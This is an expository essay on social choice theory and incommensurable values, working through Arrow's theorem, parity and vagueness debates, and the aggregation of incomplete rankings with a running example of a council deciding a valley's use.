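# Combining people's values when the values cannot be ranked on one scale

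## What social choice theory assumes about values

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' rankings into a single decision. The subject goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, who compared voting methods in eighteenth-century France. Its modern form comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who published a theorem in 1951 showing that no voting method of a very general kind can satisfy a short list of conditions that each look modest.

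Arrow's framework assumes that each person has already ranked the options. Many of the values people bring to public decisions do not obviously take that form. A person may hold several values at once, apply them differently in different settings, and find neither of two options better without thinking them equally good. Some therefore propose that groups with such values deliberate or bargain instead of voting. Whether this eliminates rankings or only moves them to a less visible part of the process depends a good deal on what the framework assumes.

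### A valley and three uses for it

Suppose a council controls a valley and can do only one of three things with it: flood it for a reservoir (A), protect the old burial ground there (B), or keep it as farmland (C).

A councillor has an *ordering* of these options if their ranking is complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, the councillor either ranks one above the other or counts them as equally good. It is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is also at least as good as C. Three options allow 13 orderings, six without ties and seven with ties.

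A ranking can also be transitive without being complete. It is then a *partial ordering*, and a pair that it leaves unranked is a *gap*. Gaps are easy to confuse with ties, because in both cases the councillor prefers neither option. But in a tie, A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as A, while in a gap neither of those statements holds.

The difference matters in practice. Suppose a councillor ranks the reservoir above the farmland. The burial ground cannot tie with both, since transitivity would then make the reservoir and the farmland tie as well. But the councillor can leave the burial ground unranked against both without any inconsistency. Ties are also fragile in a way that gaps need not be. If the reservoir and the burial ground tie, and the engineers find a slightly cheaper way to build the dam, the improved reservoir now beats the burial ground. Across a gap, the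 cheaper dam can beat the old dam and still stand unranked against the graves. (Philosophers disagree about whether such gaps are real or only a sign that someone has not finished thinking.)

Now give the council three members, each with a perfectly good ordering.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | Reservoir (A) | Burial ground (B) | Farmland (C) |
| Councillor 2 | Burial ground (B) | Farmland (C) | Reservoir (A) |
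| Councillor 3 | Farmland (C) | Reservoir (A) | Burial ground (B) |

If the three councillors vote on the options two at a time, Councillors 1 and 3 put the reservoir above the burial ground, 1 and 2 put the burial ground above the farmland, and 2 and 3 put the farmland above the reservoir. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whatever the council picks, two of its three members would prefer another option. Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

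Voting in stages does not help, because the result then depends on the order of the votes, and whoever sets that order chooses the outcome. If voters first choose between the reservoir and the burial ground, and then between the winner and the farmland, the farmland wins. If the first vote is between the burial ground and the farmland, the reservoir wins. If it is between the reservoir and the farmland, the burial ground wins.

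Cycles are uncommon in a group this small. Three councillors can rank three options without ties in 216 ways, and only 12 produce a cycle. But a council normally adopts its voting rule before it knows how its members will rank the options.

### What Arrow proved

Condorcet and Borda examined particular voting methods and looked for their faults. Arrow, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, came at the problem from the other side: he wrote down properties that a method ought to have and asked which methods have them. The input is a *profile*, a list with one ordering for each person. The output is a ranking for the group. In the form that is now standard, there are five conditions:

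- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every combination of orderings that the members could have. For three councillors and three options, that is 13 × 13 × 13, or 2,197 profiles.
- Social ordering: the result is always an ordering, never a cycle.
- The unanimity condition, also called the Pareto condition: if every councillor ranks the reservoir above the farmland, so does the council.
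- The independence condition, or independence of irrelevant alternatives: the council's ranking of the reservoir and the farmland depends only on how the councillors rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the group's ranking matches in every profile, including those where everybody else disagrees.

Arrow's theorem is that with three or more options, and at least two people, no rule satisfies all five.

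Pairwise majority voting meets every condition except social ordering, and the theorem shows that any rule meeting the other conditions fails in the same way. In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, Livson and Prokopenko (2025) prove that any rule that compares every pair of options and meets the other four conditions will, for some profile, produce a cycle through all the options. Such a cycle leaves no option in first place, whereas a smaller one might still leave some option ranked above the rest.

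The independence condition is the hardest of the five to understand intuitively, but Borda's method helps illustrate it. Each councillor gives two points to their best option, one to the middle and none to the worst. In the valley, all three options tie with three points each. If the rankings change to B–A–C for Councillor 1, C–A–B for Councillor 2 and B–C–A for Councillor 3, Councillor 1 still prefers the reservoir to the farmland, and the other two still prefer the farmland. Yet the farmland now has three points and the reservoir two, because the burial ground's place in the rankings has changed.

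Arrow thought a rule should not behave this way. The economist Ian Little objected in 1952 that if people's tastes change, one should expect a new social ranking, and there is no reason for it to resemble the old one in any particular respect. The theorem cannot settle this argument, because it shows that no rule can satisfy all five conditions but leaves open which of them a group should give up.

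The theorem covers every rule that works from orderings alone, except when there are only two options. For that case, Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, sets out an older positive result due to Kenneth May. With two options and an odd number of voters, majority voting is the only rule that always names one winner, treats the voters alike, treats the options alike and never makes an option lose because someone has moved it up. If the farmland were no longer an option, the council could choose between the remaining two by majority vote.

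The theorem also does not apply where the members' rankings are known to fall into a narrower range, as Arrow himself acknowledged. If people are dividing a pie and each cares only about the size of their own slice, a rule does not need to handle people who want less. The theorem does not cover rules that use more than rankings either, such as scores or measures of how much each person stands to gain. Arrow left out strength of preference because he saw no meaningful way to add one person's utility to another's. Readers who reject that view can avoid the theorem's conclusion without relying on deliberation or bargaining.

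Critics have also objected to the demand that the result be an ordering. The economist James Buchanan complained in 1954 that Arrow had applied a standard of rationality for individuals to groups. Arrow later defended the demand by arguing that without transitivity, the outcome depends on the path the group takes to reach it. The valley agenda shows why that might matter.

Arrow's theorem implies that a group cannot count on having a common ranking built only from its members' rankings if it also insists on the other conditions. In 1982 the political scientist William Riker went much further than the theorem does, concluding that democracy, understood as government by the will of the people, is an incoherent illusion. A council without a common ranking can still have fair ways to decide about a valley.

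### What an ordering leaves out

Arrow distinguished people's tastes in their own consumption from their socially directed values, and held that both shape how they rank the options. But his rules use only the resulting rankings. Councillor 2 may put the burial ground first because her grandparents are buried there or because a friend will lose money if the dam goes ahead, and the profile is the same either way. The economist Amartya Sen criticised the broader doctrine behind this, which he called welfarism. Under welfarism, people's motives, rights and equality can affect the social ranking only to the extent that individual preferences already reflect them. The unanimity condition is a limited form of this doctrine, because it requires the group to rank one option above another whenever everyone does, whatever their reasons.

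The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor gives a richer account of choice by separating weak from strong evaluation. Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, illustrates the difference with ice cream and a drowning child. Picking vanilla over strawberry is weak evaluation, because the person just feels like vanilla and may feel like strawberry tomorrow. But someone who drops the ice cream to save the child sees saving the child as more worthy, and could not dismiss the matter because they didn't feel like it that day. Strong evaluation involves distinctions of worth, such as noble and base or profound and superficial. In Taylor's view, people use these standards to judge their own desires, and the standards do not get their validity from those desires.

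In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental", a working definition they credit to Taylor. Their example is a person choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with an old friend. The person needs a restaurant that is open and wants one that allows for intimacy. Both are criteria, but only intimacy expresses something the person cares about beyond getting dinner.

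Read literally, the definition is broader than Taylor's idea. It would count the taste of vanilla as a value, because taste is a criterion and people don't usually want it as a means to anything else, but Taylor's idea would exclude it as a textbook case of weak evaluation. Klingefjord and colleagues address this by also requiring that a value involve something the chooser wants to uphold, honour or cherish. They don't adopt Taylor's further claim that such standards hold independently of anyone's desires, so a council could use their definition without taking a view on that claim.

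The definition also separates values from slogans. Klingefjord and colleagues asked people how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. "Pro-choice" is a position, while a value in their sense is closer to asking whether the answer helps her make her own choice without pushing some other agenda. People on the other side of the dispute spoke of helping her find someone in her life with more experience who could offer perspective. Values described this way include a good deal of information about what would count as acting on them.

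A value described with its content, reasons and context is a *thick value*. The term comes from *Full-Stack Alignment* (December 2025), a paper by Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues on aligning AI systems and institutions with what people care about. The three people who wrote the earlier definition also worked on this paper. They and their colleagues borrow "thick" from philosophy, where it describes evaluative concepts, and from anthropology, where it describes accounts of a practice that include its meaning. *Full-Stack Alignment* mainly criticises the habit of modelling people by preference orderings, on the grounds that an ordering captures "the what of a choice, not the why".

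One criticism of using preference orderings to represent values is that they mix values with everything else that affects behaviour. A person who puts career before relationships has the same ordering whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. Another criticism is that orderings leave out reasons, so a dispute about free speech and harmful content appears as two groups with opposite tastes, even though each side has arguments that the other could answer. A third is that orderings represent social meaning poorly. In some places people bow in greeting to show respect, and a model that just assigns the bower a private reward for bowing leaves out that meaning.

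Rankings leave out people's reasons, which would help predict how they respond to new evidence. In the valley, suppose two councillors both rank the burial ground first and the reservoir last. One believes that the living owe something to the dead, and the other doubts that the dam would hold. A reliable geological survey showing that the dam would hold should change the second councillor's ranking but not the first's. Nobody could predict this difference from their identical rankings.

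Economists can answer some of this by discounting choices that people make under addiction, or by correcting preferences for bias and poor information. Edelman and colleagues reply that these corrections need a prior judgement about which influences are distorting, and that a preference ordering cannot supply that judgement. I see no easy answer to their reply for anyone who wants preferences to measure how well people's lives go, but it does not affect Arrow's theorem.

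A councillor with thick reasons can still have a complete, transitive ranking of the options, and three such councillors can still produce the cycle. Klingefjord and colleagues point to work in the theory of choice on how to calculate preferences from underlying values. Where that calculation succeeds for every pair of options, it produces the kind of individual ranking that Arrow starts from. Thick models are also mostly theoretical, with few implementations, according to Edelman and colleagues.

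### Three departures from Arrow's starting point

If thick values conflict with Arrow's framework, they must do so because of some more specific feature. Three candidates often occur together: incompleteness, context-dependence and plurality. Edelman and colleagues combine the first two when they object to a "complete, context-independent ordering". The three features affect different assumptions, and a person's values can have any one of them without the others.

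Plurality is the fact that people hold several values. A councillor may care about the water supply, graves and local food, and each of these may rank the three options differently. *The engaged view and the reality of value*, a reconstruction of Taylor's position, defends the view that such goods are irreducibly plural, meaning that no single master value underlies them. Plurality bears on the assumption that each person gives the rule one ranking, having already weighed their values. It does not yet call completeness or transitivity into question. If the councillor can combine the separate rankings by weighing water, graves and food against each other, and always reaches a verdict, the verdicts may form an ordinary ordering, in which case Arrow's theorem applies to the council as before.

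Context dependence means that a person's ranking changes with the situation, which challenges the assumption that one fixed ranking represents that person. In the milder of its two forms, a councillor ranks the reservoir above the burial ground in a drought and below it in a run of wet years. A modeller can deal with this by including the weather in the options, so that "a reservoir during a drought" becomes a separate option. And since the council decides in one particular year, its members may all have ordinary orderings on the day of the vote.

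The serious form of the problem arises when a person's ranking of two options depends on what else is available. Suppose a councillor chooses the reservoir over the burial ground when those are the only options, because the town needs some use from the valley. If farming is also possible, she thinks flooding the graves would be callous and ranks the burial ground above the reservoir, so no single ranking of the two describes her. Her case concerns whether she has a stable ranking to contribute to the group's decision. It does not breach the independence condition, which restricts how the group's ranking responds to its members' rankings.

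Gaps in a person's ranking violate only the assumption of completeness. A councillor may always rank the reservoir above the farmland, whatever else is on offer, and have no ranking of either against the burial ground. Taylor's account does not by itself imply that such gaps occur. Calling one thing higher or nobler than another ranks them, so a person whose distinctions of worth covered every case would have no gaps. Plural values make gaps more plausible, since water and graves have no obvious common measure, but people often compare things without one.

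Of the three, a gap most directly takes a councillor outside the theorem as Arrow stated it. All 2,197 profiles in the unrestricted domain are lists of complete orderings, so the domain does not include the profile of a council where one member's ranking has a gap.

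## Arguments over whether plural values can be ranked

A councillor may put neither the reservoir nor the burial ground above the other because the two cannot be ranked, because the word "better" is vague, or because she lacks some knowledge that would settle the matter. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about which explanation is right, and the answer affects what kind of ranking she can bring to the council.

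The usual term for such pairs is *incommensurable*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses it for two options when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Some writers use the word for options that lack a common unit of measurement, which is a much weaker condition.

### Why several values need not produce a gap

People often compare things that have no common measure. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays on the subject, points out that one option can be morally better than another without being better by an exact amount, such as 2.34 units. A councillor can rank the burial ground above the farmland without knowing how much farmland it is worth.

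Some pairs of options are easy to rank even for someone who cannot weigh one value against another. In *Dimensions of value*, Hedden and Muñoz defend the principle that an option is better overall if it is better in one respect and at least as good in all the others. If one design for the dam stores more water than another and floods exactly the same land and graves, it is better.

In *Problems of Incommensurability*, Boot adds two more conditions that values without a common unit must meet before they can block a comparison. First, neither value can be definitely more important than the other. If liberty matters more than extra wealth, a society with basic liberties and enough wealth ranks above a richer society without those liberties. Second, the differences between the options must be significant, since a great deal more liberty outweighs a trivial loss of equality.

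Boot gives a health budget as an example that meets all the conditions. Of 1,000 patients with a disease, 500 have a serious form and 500 a milder one, and the money covers only 500 treatments. Treatment gives each seriously ill patient one extra quality-adjusted year of life and each of the others two. Treating the seriously ill is better in terms of need, but treating the others is better in terms of benefit. In Boot's view, neither policy is better overall, and they are not even roughly equal.

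A gap in the ranking does not strictly require plural values either. John Stuart Mill thought that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and Chang has suggested that a single value with two such aspects could leave some pairs unranked. Whether a person holds one value or several, showing that gaps exist takes a further argument.

### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument of this kind uses an example that the philosopher Joseph Raz published in 1986. A person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two careers were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. But a slight improvement does not appear to settle the choice, so the two careers were not equally good.

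In one version by Chang, the clarinettist gets a raise of ten dollars. The idea is older than Raz's example, though the early versions were about preferences. Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and in 1958 Duncan Luce presented a version that he credited to Howard Raiffa.

In the valley, let A+ be the reservoir (A) with a slightly cheaper dam and no other change. The premises are then:

- Neither the reservoir (A) nor the burial ground (B) is better than the other.
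- The cheaper reservoir (A+) is better than the original reservoir (A).
- The cheaper reservoir (A+) is not better than the burial ground (B).

If A and B were equally good, the cheaper dam would make A+ better than B, as the earlier comparison of ties and gaps showed. That contradicts the last premise. A and B are therefore not equally good, and since neither is better, they are incommensurable.

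*The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl 2022) shows that the reasoning is valid as long as "at least as good as" is transitive. Hardly anyone would deny that the cheaper dam is an improvement. The premises open to question are the two negative judgements, that A is not better than B and that A+ is not better than B. A councillor who makes them might be right, but she might also have moved too quickly from "I can't see that the reservoir is better" to "the reservoir is not better". Most of the dispute is about that step.

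### A real gap

According to *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy* (Constantinescu 2011), Raz held that when two options are incomparable, it is simply false that one is better than the other, that it is worse, or that they are equally good.

Apart from the small-improvement argument, the main support for this view comes from trade-offs. The reservoir is better for the water supply, and the burial ground is better for honouring the dead. Any overall verdict would depend on how these two values are weighted, and nothing seems to favour one set of weights over the others. The economist Amartya Sen reasoned similarly about inequality. He wrote that the idea of inequality has several aspects, and that when these conflict they may yield only an incomplete ranking of income distributions.

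If the dam became cheap enough and the reservoir large enough, most councillors would rank the reservoir above the burial ground. If the gap had sharp edges, one particular pound of savings would move the reservoir from unranked to better, which is hard to believe. But if the edges are blurred, "better" is vague at least there, and vagueness might explain the middle of the gap as well.

If Raz is right, the councillor gives the council a partial ordering, in which the burial ground is not ranked against either reservoir. Further study of the valley will not complete her ranking, so a method for combining views has to work with incomplete rankings.

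### Parity

Chang agrees that none of the three usual relations holds in Raz's example, but she denies that the careers are therefore incomparable in value. That would follow only if "better", "worse" and "equally good" were the only ways two things can compare. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) argues for a fourth relation, which she calls being *on a par*.

Chang uses the chaining argument to show that such options are comparable. Mozart and Michelangelo were both highly creative, and it seems wrong to call either more creative than the other or to call them equally creative. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a sculptor clearly less creative than Mozart. This last sculptor is comparable with Mozart because he is less creative. Chang then relies on the intuition that "a small unidimensional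 difference cannot trigger incomparability where before there was comparability". So the second-to-last sculptor is also comparable with Mozart, and so is the one before him, all the way back to Michelangelo.

The same argument would work with a series of reservoirs, each holding a little less water than the last, that ends with one clearly not worth the loss of the graves. If we work back up the series, we find that the original reservoir is also comparable with the burial ground. Since the reservoir is not better, worse or equal, the two must stand in some fourth relation.

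Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument has the same structure as the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, but removing enough grains does. If "comparable with" is vague, many small steps could lead from comparable to incomparable even though no single step seems to do so. Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, replies that "comparable" could be vague only if one of the relations that make it up, such as "better than", were also vague. That reply would not reassure anyone who thinks "better than" is obviously vague.

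Henrik Andersson argues in *Parity and Comparability* that the principle about small differences may assume what Chang wants to prove, and that it leaves very little room for anything to be incomparable. Chang answers that she applies the principle only to a limited set of cases, including the comparison of Mozart and Michelangelo. This restriction makes the principle easier to defend, but her argument then depends heavily on whether readers share her intuition about those two artists.

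Parity can also be defended without the chaining argument. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz defines value relations by the preferences that it would be reasonable to have. One option is better than another if it would be unreasonable not to prefer it, and two options are on a par if it would be reasonable to prefer either. This fits the valley well, since one councillor could prefer the reservoir and another the burial ground without either making a mistake. The definition also allows up to 15 logically possible relations, compared with Chang's four. Dorr and colleagues reject it because it allows A to be at least as good as B, and B not to be at least as good as A, without A being better than B.

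Parity gives the council a fourth relation besides the usual three. If the council asks only whether the reservoir is at least as good as the burial ground, and then the reverse, both answers are "no", as they would be for a gap. It would need a separate question to tell the two apart. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that ranges of scores cannot represent parity, so the council could not avoid the problem by giving each option a range and treating overlapping ranges as parity.

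### Vagueness

"Bald" is vague because it has borderline cases, and counting hairs cannot settle exactly how many a man must lose to be bald. Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, argues that what people call incommensurability is likewise vagueness in the expression "better than".

He holds one option fixed and compares it with a graded series of alternatives. In one example, a government must choose between preserving a rainforest and opening it to commercial use. Commercial use is better if the economic benefits are enormous, and preservation is better if they are minute. There may be a zone in between where neither answer seems right. Comparing the protected burial ground with a series of ever more useful reservoirs would show the same pattern.

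Broome distinguishes two possibilities in that zone. It might be false that the reservoir is better and also false that the burial ground is better. He calls this hard indeterminacy, and it matches Raz's gap. Or both claims might be neither true nor false. He calls this soft indeterminacy, and it is just vagueness.

Broome uses a *collapsing principle* to rule out a hard zone with blurred edges: if it is false that Y is better than X, and not false that X is better than Y, then X is better than Y. To support it, he imagines that a new suburb of Canberra must be named after the greatest Australian who does not yet have a suburb. If it is false that Wye was greater than Exe, but not false that Exe was greater than Wye, the suburb should obviously be named after Exe. Broome thinks this could not be so obvious unless Exe was greater.

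If a reservoir lay on the blurred upper edge of a supposed gap, it would be false that the burial ground is better than the reservoir, and neither true nor false that the reservoir is better than the burial ground. The collapsing principle would then imply that the reservoir is better, so it could not be on a blurred edge. A hard gap would therefore need sharp edges. Broome concludes that the comparison is vague throughout the zone.

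Erik Carlson had already called the principle dubious in *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004), and Elson later found a counterexample. In it, he prefers large countries for his holidays, but has no preference among large ones or among those that are not large. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. It is false that Ireland is better than France, but not false that France is better than Ireland. The collapsing principle therefore implies that France is definitely better, which requires France to be definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large.

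In a later chapter, *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome accepts that this refutes the principle as a universal rule, though he thinks it may still hold in ordinary cases. He now gives more weight to the idea that options improve gradually, so that a reservoir should do steadily better against the burial ground as it gets more useful. Vagueness accounts for this, because a more useful reservoir beats the burial ground on more of the acceptable ways of making "better" precise. Inside a hard gap, every reservoir is simply neither better nor worse than the burial ground, however useful it is. Broome admits that this evidence is inconclusive too.

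Elson (2017), in *Incommensurability as vagueness*, defends the vagueness view without the collapsing principle, arguing that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of incommensurability. By contrast, Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, builds a model that allows for both. Vagueness therefore explains part of what makes incommensurability puzzling, but without the collapsing principle there is no proof that it explains all of it.

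Chang has two objections to the vagueness view. One is that stipulation settles vague cases but not hard choices. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, people can settle the question by deciding to count him as bald. But stipulating that banking is a better career than interior design leaves open which is better. Dorr and colleagues doubt this contrast. "Good career" is plainly vague, yet arguments about exactly which careers count as good seem as substantive as arguments about which of two careers is better.

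Chang's other objection concerns a series of choices. Suppose the council picks the burial ground over the cheaper reservoir (A+), and later gives up the burial ground for the original reservoir (A). It ends up with A when it could have had A+, which is better. No single acceptable way of making "better" precise would support both choices, so on the vagueness view the council has made a mistake somewhere. Chang thinks people may rationally change direction even when they end up with a worse option, and that the purpose of hard choices is to give them this freedom. Broome thinks the council has made an error and that a good theory should explain it. Anyone without a firm opinion about such reversals will not find this objection decisive.

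On the vagueness view, the councillor brings a set of admissible orderings, one for each acceptable way of making "better" precise. Of the 13 possible orderings of A, A+ and B, five put the cheaper reservoir above the original. The burial ground can be above both, below both, between them, or tied with either. If all five are admissible, the only ranking they share is A+ above A, and a council that kept only this shared ranking would have the same partial ordering as on Raz's view. But the full set can contain more information than the shared ranking. A councillor might admit only the two orderings with the burial ground at the top or the bottom. The shared ranking would be the same, but the lower price would never change whether the reservoir ranks above the burial ground.

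Vagueness may also enter in more than one place. Piggins and Salles (2007) distinguish a person whose own preferences are indeterminate from a planner who finds it indeterminate which state is better for society. A council whose members all have definite rankings could still find it vague which option is better for the town.

### Ignorance and the language of comparison

Perhaps one option is better, or they are exactly equal, and the councillor does not know which. Sometimes she could find out by reading the engineers' report or thinking longer about what the graves mean to the families. A more radical version of this view holds that all vague words, even "bald", have exact boundaries that nobody can discover. On that view, there is also an exact price at which the dam becomes better than the burial ground, and at least one of the negative judgements in the small-improvement argument can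 be false without anyone being able to tell.

Many people find such hidden boundaries hard to believe. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that some comparisons are inherently imprecise, and that this imprecision is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts". If he was right, even a perfectly informed councillor would find no exact price. Defenders of hidden boundaries can reply that a hidden boundary is no stranger here than in the case of baldness, but that will persuade only people who already accept one for baldness.

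If the councillor can't compare two options only because she doesn't know how they rank, she still has a complete ranking, which would keep her within Arrow's framework. But she can't write that ranking on a ballot, and if the council makes her fill in the missing comparison, she will be guessing.

Dorr and colleagues defend completeness from a different direction, the logic of ordinary comparisons. Their thesis, which they call Comparability, covers every comparative in natural language, from "better" to "funnier". If two things can have a quality at all, then one has it at least as much as the other. (The square root of two has no height, so the thesis does not require a verdict on whether it is taller than the Eiffel Tower.)

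Part of their evidence is how people reason. From "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's", almost anyone would infer that Kyle's paper is better. If some papers could not be ranked against each other, the premise could be true and the conclusion false, so the inference ought to sound risky. People don't reason this way about relations that can clearly fail to hold in both directions. For example, nobody infers from "my carburettor is not part of your computer" that the computer is part of the carburettor.

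Another argument starts from the principle, called Strong Monotonicity, that a good career is better than a career that is not good. If a series of careers as a clarinettist, each paying ten dollars a year more than the last, starts with careers that are not good and ends with careers that are, then somewhere in the series a career that is not good comes just before one that is. According to the small-improvement argument, some legal career should be unranked against both. But if the legal career is good, it is better than the lower-paid musical career, and if it is not good, it is worse than the higher-paid one, so either way it is ranked against one of them.

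Someone who believes in gaps could say that the gaps disappear exactly where careers start to be good, but this looks arbitrary, and the same problem would arise again for "very good" and "extremely good". The other option is to reject Strong Monotonicity. Risberg and Carlsson (2024) reply to the arguments from this principle and defend the possibility that some things are incomparable in value.

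Dorr and colleagues also suggest why the small-improvement argument seems convincing. When people judge that neither career is better, they may only mean that neither is definitely better. Alternatively, the standard of comparison may shift partway through the argument. The head of a hiring committee might say that two candidates have equally good CVs. This would not commit her to preferring one of them if he had taught one more class, because she was speaking at a coarse level of detail and the extra class draws attention to a finer one. If the first premise about the valley is true only at the coarse level, and the cheaper dam counts as better only at the fine level, the premises are never all true together.

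I find this a strong objection to treating the small-improvement argument as proof of a gap. The positive case for Comparability is less secure. It assumes that every statement is either true or not true even when its words are vague, an assumption some philosophers of vagueness reject. In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl draw further controversial conclusions about preference and choice from Comparability, and acknowledge that opponents may count these as more reasons to reject it.

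Even if Comparability is true, it establishes only that the reservoir is at least as good as the burial ground or the reverse, and does not establish which. Dorr and colleagues treat apparent gaps as borderline cases, so the councillor still brings either a set of admissible orderings or a single unknown one, depending on which theory of vagueness is correct.

### Refusing to compare

The councillor has tried to compare the options and failed, but some people think that it would be wrong even to try. Raz asks how someone would react if offered a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant, and he thinks this is partly because refusing to measure companionship against money is part of what companionship means. He writes that "belief in incommensurability is itself a qualification for having certain relations".

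Raz holds that a person willing to trade companionship for money may live a fulfilling life but is not capable of that sort of companionship. He does not mean that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who made the trade would be acting against reason, and he denies this.

Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. That may be a weakness in a theory of value, but it describes a divided council quite well. A councillor whose family has graves in the valley may take part in a practice that forbids putting a price on them, while a colleague who moved to the town last year does not.

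The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives a broader account, in which a thing is good, roughly, if it is rational to value it, and people value different things in different ways. She thinks there is no truth about which of two goods is better overall when comparing them would serve no practical purpose. For example, ranking every work of art by its intrinsic merit would be foolish and boring, and it makes sense to choose what to do on a free Sunday afternoon on a whim. She also thinks some goods have such different roles that comparing them directly is incoherent. A person who could save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship would ordinarily think about what they owe their mother and their friend, rather than compare the total value of each.

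Chang replies that people sometimes need to make the comparisons that Anderson calls pointless, and that few choices resemble the free Sunday. She also denies that two goods must share a property before anyone can compare them. The first reply is hard to reject in the case of the valley, where the council can do only one of three things and so has a practical reason to compare them. But Anderson's example of the mother and the friend suggests that the council could instead ask what it owes to the dead and to people who need water, without estimating the total value of each option.

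This councillor refuses to rank the two options, and her refusal is easy to misread. If she says that no amount of water could justify flooding the graves, she has ranked the burial ground above every reservoir, and an ordinary ordering can record that. But she gives no ranking if she says that nobody should weigh graves against water. Her blank ballot would then look the same as one from a colleague who had tried to compare the two and found that they could not be ranked. If the clerk entered the blank as a tie, the record would wrongly show that she had made the comparison.

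## Arrow's theorem when rankings have gaps

Arrow's theorem, as he stated it, does not cover a councillor whose ranking has a gap. Whether the council avoids the theorem's impossibility result depends on whether its own ranking is also allowed to have gaps.

### If the council's ranking must be complete

Suppose the members may submit any partial ordering, but the council must produce a complete one. Three options allow 29 partial orderings, of which 13 are complete, so three members can now produce 24,389 profiles instead of 2,197. The larger set includes all the original profiles, in which no member's ranking has gaps. On those profiles the rule still faces exactly the problem Arrow described, and under his conditions one member dictates.

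Social choice theorists had long made this argument informally. In *Aggregating Incomplete Lists*, Puppe and Tasnádi (2025) prove it formally for rankings without ties, but the proof needs an extra premise. Someone who dictates when all rankings are complete need not dictate when some have gaps. In their example, adapted to the valley, one councillor ranks the burial ground above the farmland and leaves out the reservoir. A second ranks the burial ground above the reservoir and leaves out the farmland. The rule puts the farmland first, the burial ground second and the reservoir last. When the second councillor adds the farmland at the top of her list, the farmland drops to second place in the rule's ranking.

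To exclude such cases, Puppe and Tasnádi add a condition called information monotonicity. If the council already ranks the reservoir above the burial ground, and a member who had left that pair open now ranks the reservoir higher, the council must still do so too. Under this condition, the member who dictates the outcome for complete profiles also dictates it for all the others, in the sense that the council adopts every comparison she makes.

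Even that does not give the council a workable rule, because a dictator whose ranking has gaps breaks the independence condition. Suppose she hands in a blank sheet. The council must still produce a complete ranking, say the reservoir first, then the burial ground, then the farmland. The next day she adds a single comparison, ranking the farmland above the reservoir. Nobody has changed their view of the reservoir against the burial ground, or of the burial ground against the farmland, so independence preserves both of those rankings. Transitivity then puts the reservoir above the farmland, which contradicts the one comparison she made. Arrow's theorem left dictatorship as a rule that meets his other conditions, but here no rule meets the unanimity condition, independence and information monotonicity together.

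Puppe and Tasnádi do find a way to avoid Arrow's impossibility if the members' rankings are more restricted. Suppose the council can fill everyone's gaps so that the completed rankings are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be placed on one line so that each member likes options less the further they lie from their favourite in either direction. With an odd number of members, majority voting on the completed rankings never cycles. This rule treats the members alike and meets the unanimity condition, but it guarantees independence only for pairs that every member has ranked.

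For other pairs, the outcome can depend on how the clerk fills the gaps. Suppose one councillor ranks the reservoir first, the burial ground second and the farmland last. Another ranks the burial ground first, the farmland second and the reservoir last. The third says only that the reservoir is better than the farmland. If the clerk completes the third ranking with the burial ground on top, the burial ground wins. If the clerk puts it in the middle, the reservoir wins. Both completions are single-peaked, so the condition doesn't determine which one the clerk should use.

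### The unanimity rule and its cost

Now let the council's ranking have gaps as well. Under the unanimity rule, the council ranks one option at least as high as another exactly when every member does. If the members conflict over a pair, the council leaves it unranked.

*Aggregating partially ordered preferences* (Pini, Rossi and colleagues, 2008) points out that this rule meets the unanimity and independence conditions and has no dictator. The council's ranking is also transitive, so completeness is the only one of Arrow's requirements that the rule fails. The rule compares two options using only the members' rankings of those two, so other options cannot affect their comparison. Any member can block a comparison, so nobody else can impose one. The ranking is transitive because each member's own ranking is. If every member ranks the reservoir at least as high as the burial ground, and the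 burial ground at least as high as the farmland, then every member ranks the reservoir at least as high as the farmland, and so does the council.

The unanimity rule ranks nothing in the council whose majorities form a cycle, because the councillors disagree about every pair. Cycles are unusual, but this outcome is common. Of the 216 ways in which three councillors can rank three options without ties, 102 leave every pair unranked.

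Larger bodies rank far fewer pairs. Suppose ten people have strict rankings that are random and independent of each other. All ten prefer the reservoir to the burial ground with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and all ten prefer the burial ground with the same probability, so the council ranks the pair with probability 1 in 512. People's views are not random, but even near-agreement often leaves a pair unranked. If each member independently has a 95% chance of preferring the reservoir, a body of ten ranks the pair about 60% of the time, and a body of a hundred less than 1% of the time.

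Every member has a veto and can use it without opposing anything. Eisermann (2018), in *Arrovian Juntas*, notes that if one person insists that two options are incomparable, they are incomparable for the whole group. A tie does not have this effect. Suppose nine members rank the reservoir above the burial ground. If the tenth calls them equally good, the council ranks the reservoir higher, but if she leaves the pair unranked, the council does too. A clerk who records the blank as a tie therefore removes the tenth member's veto.

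### Why the other rules are oligarchies

Two older results suggest that a rule can avoid all these vetoes only by taking power away from some of the members.

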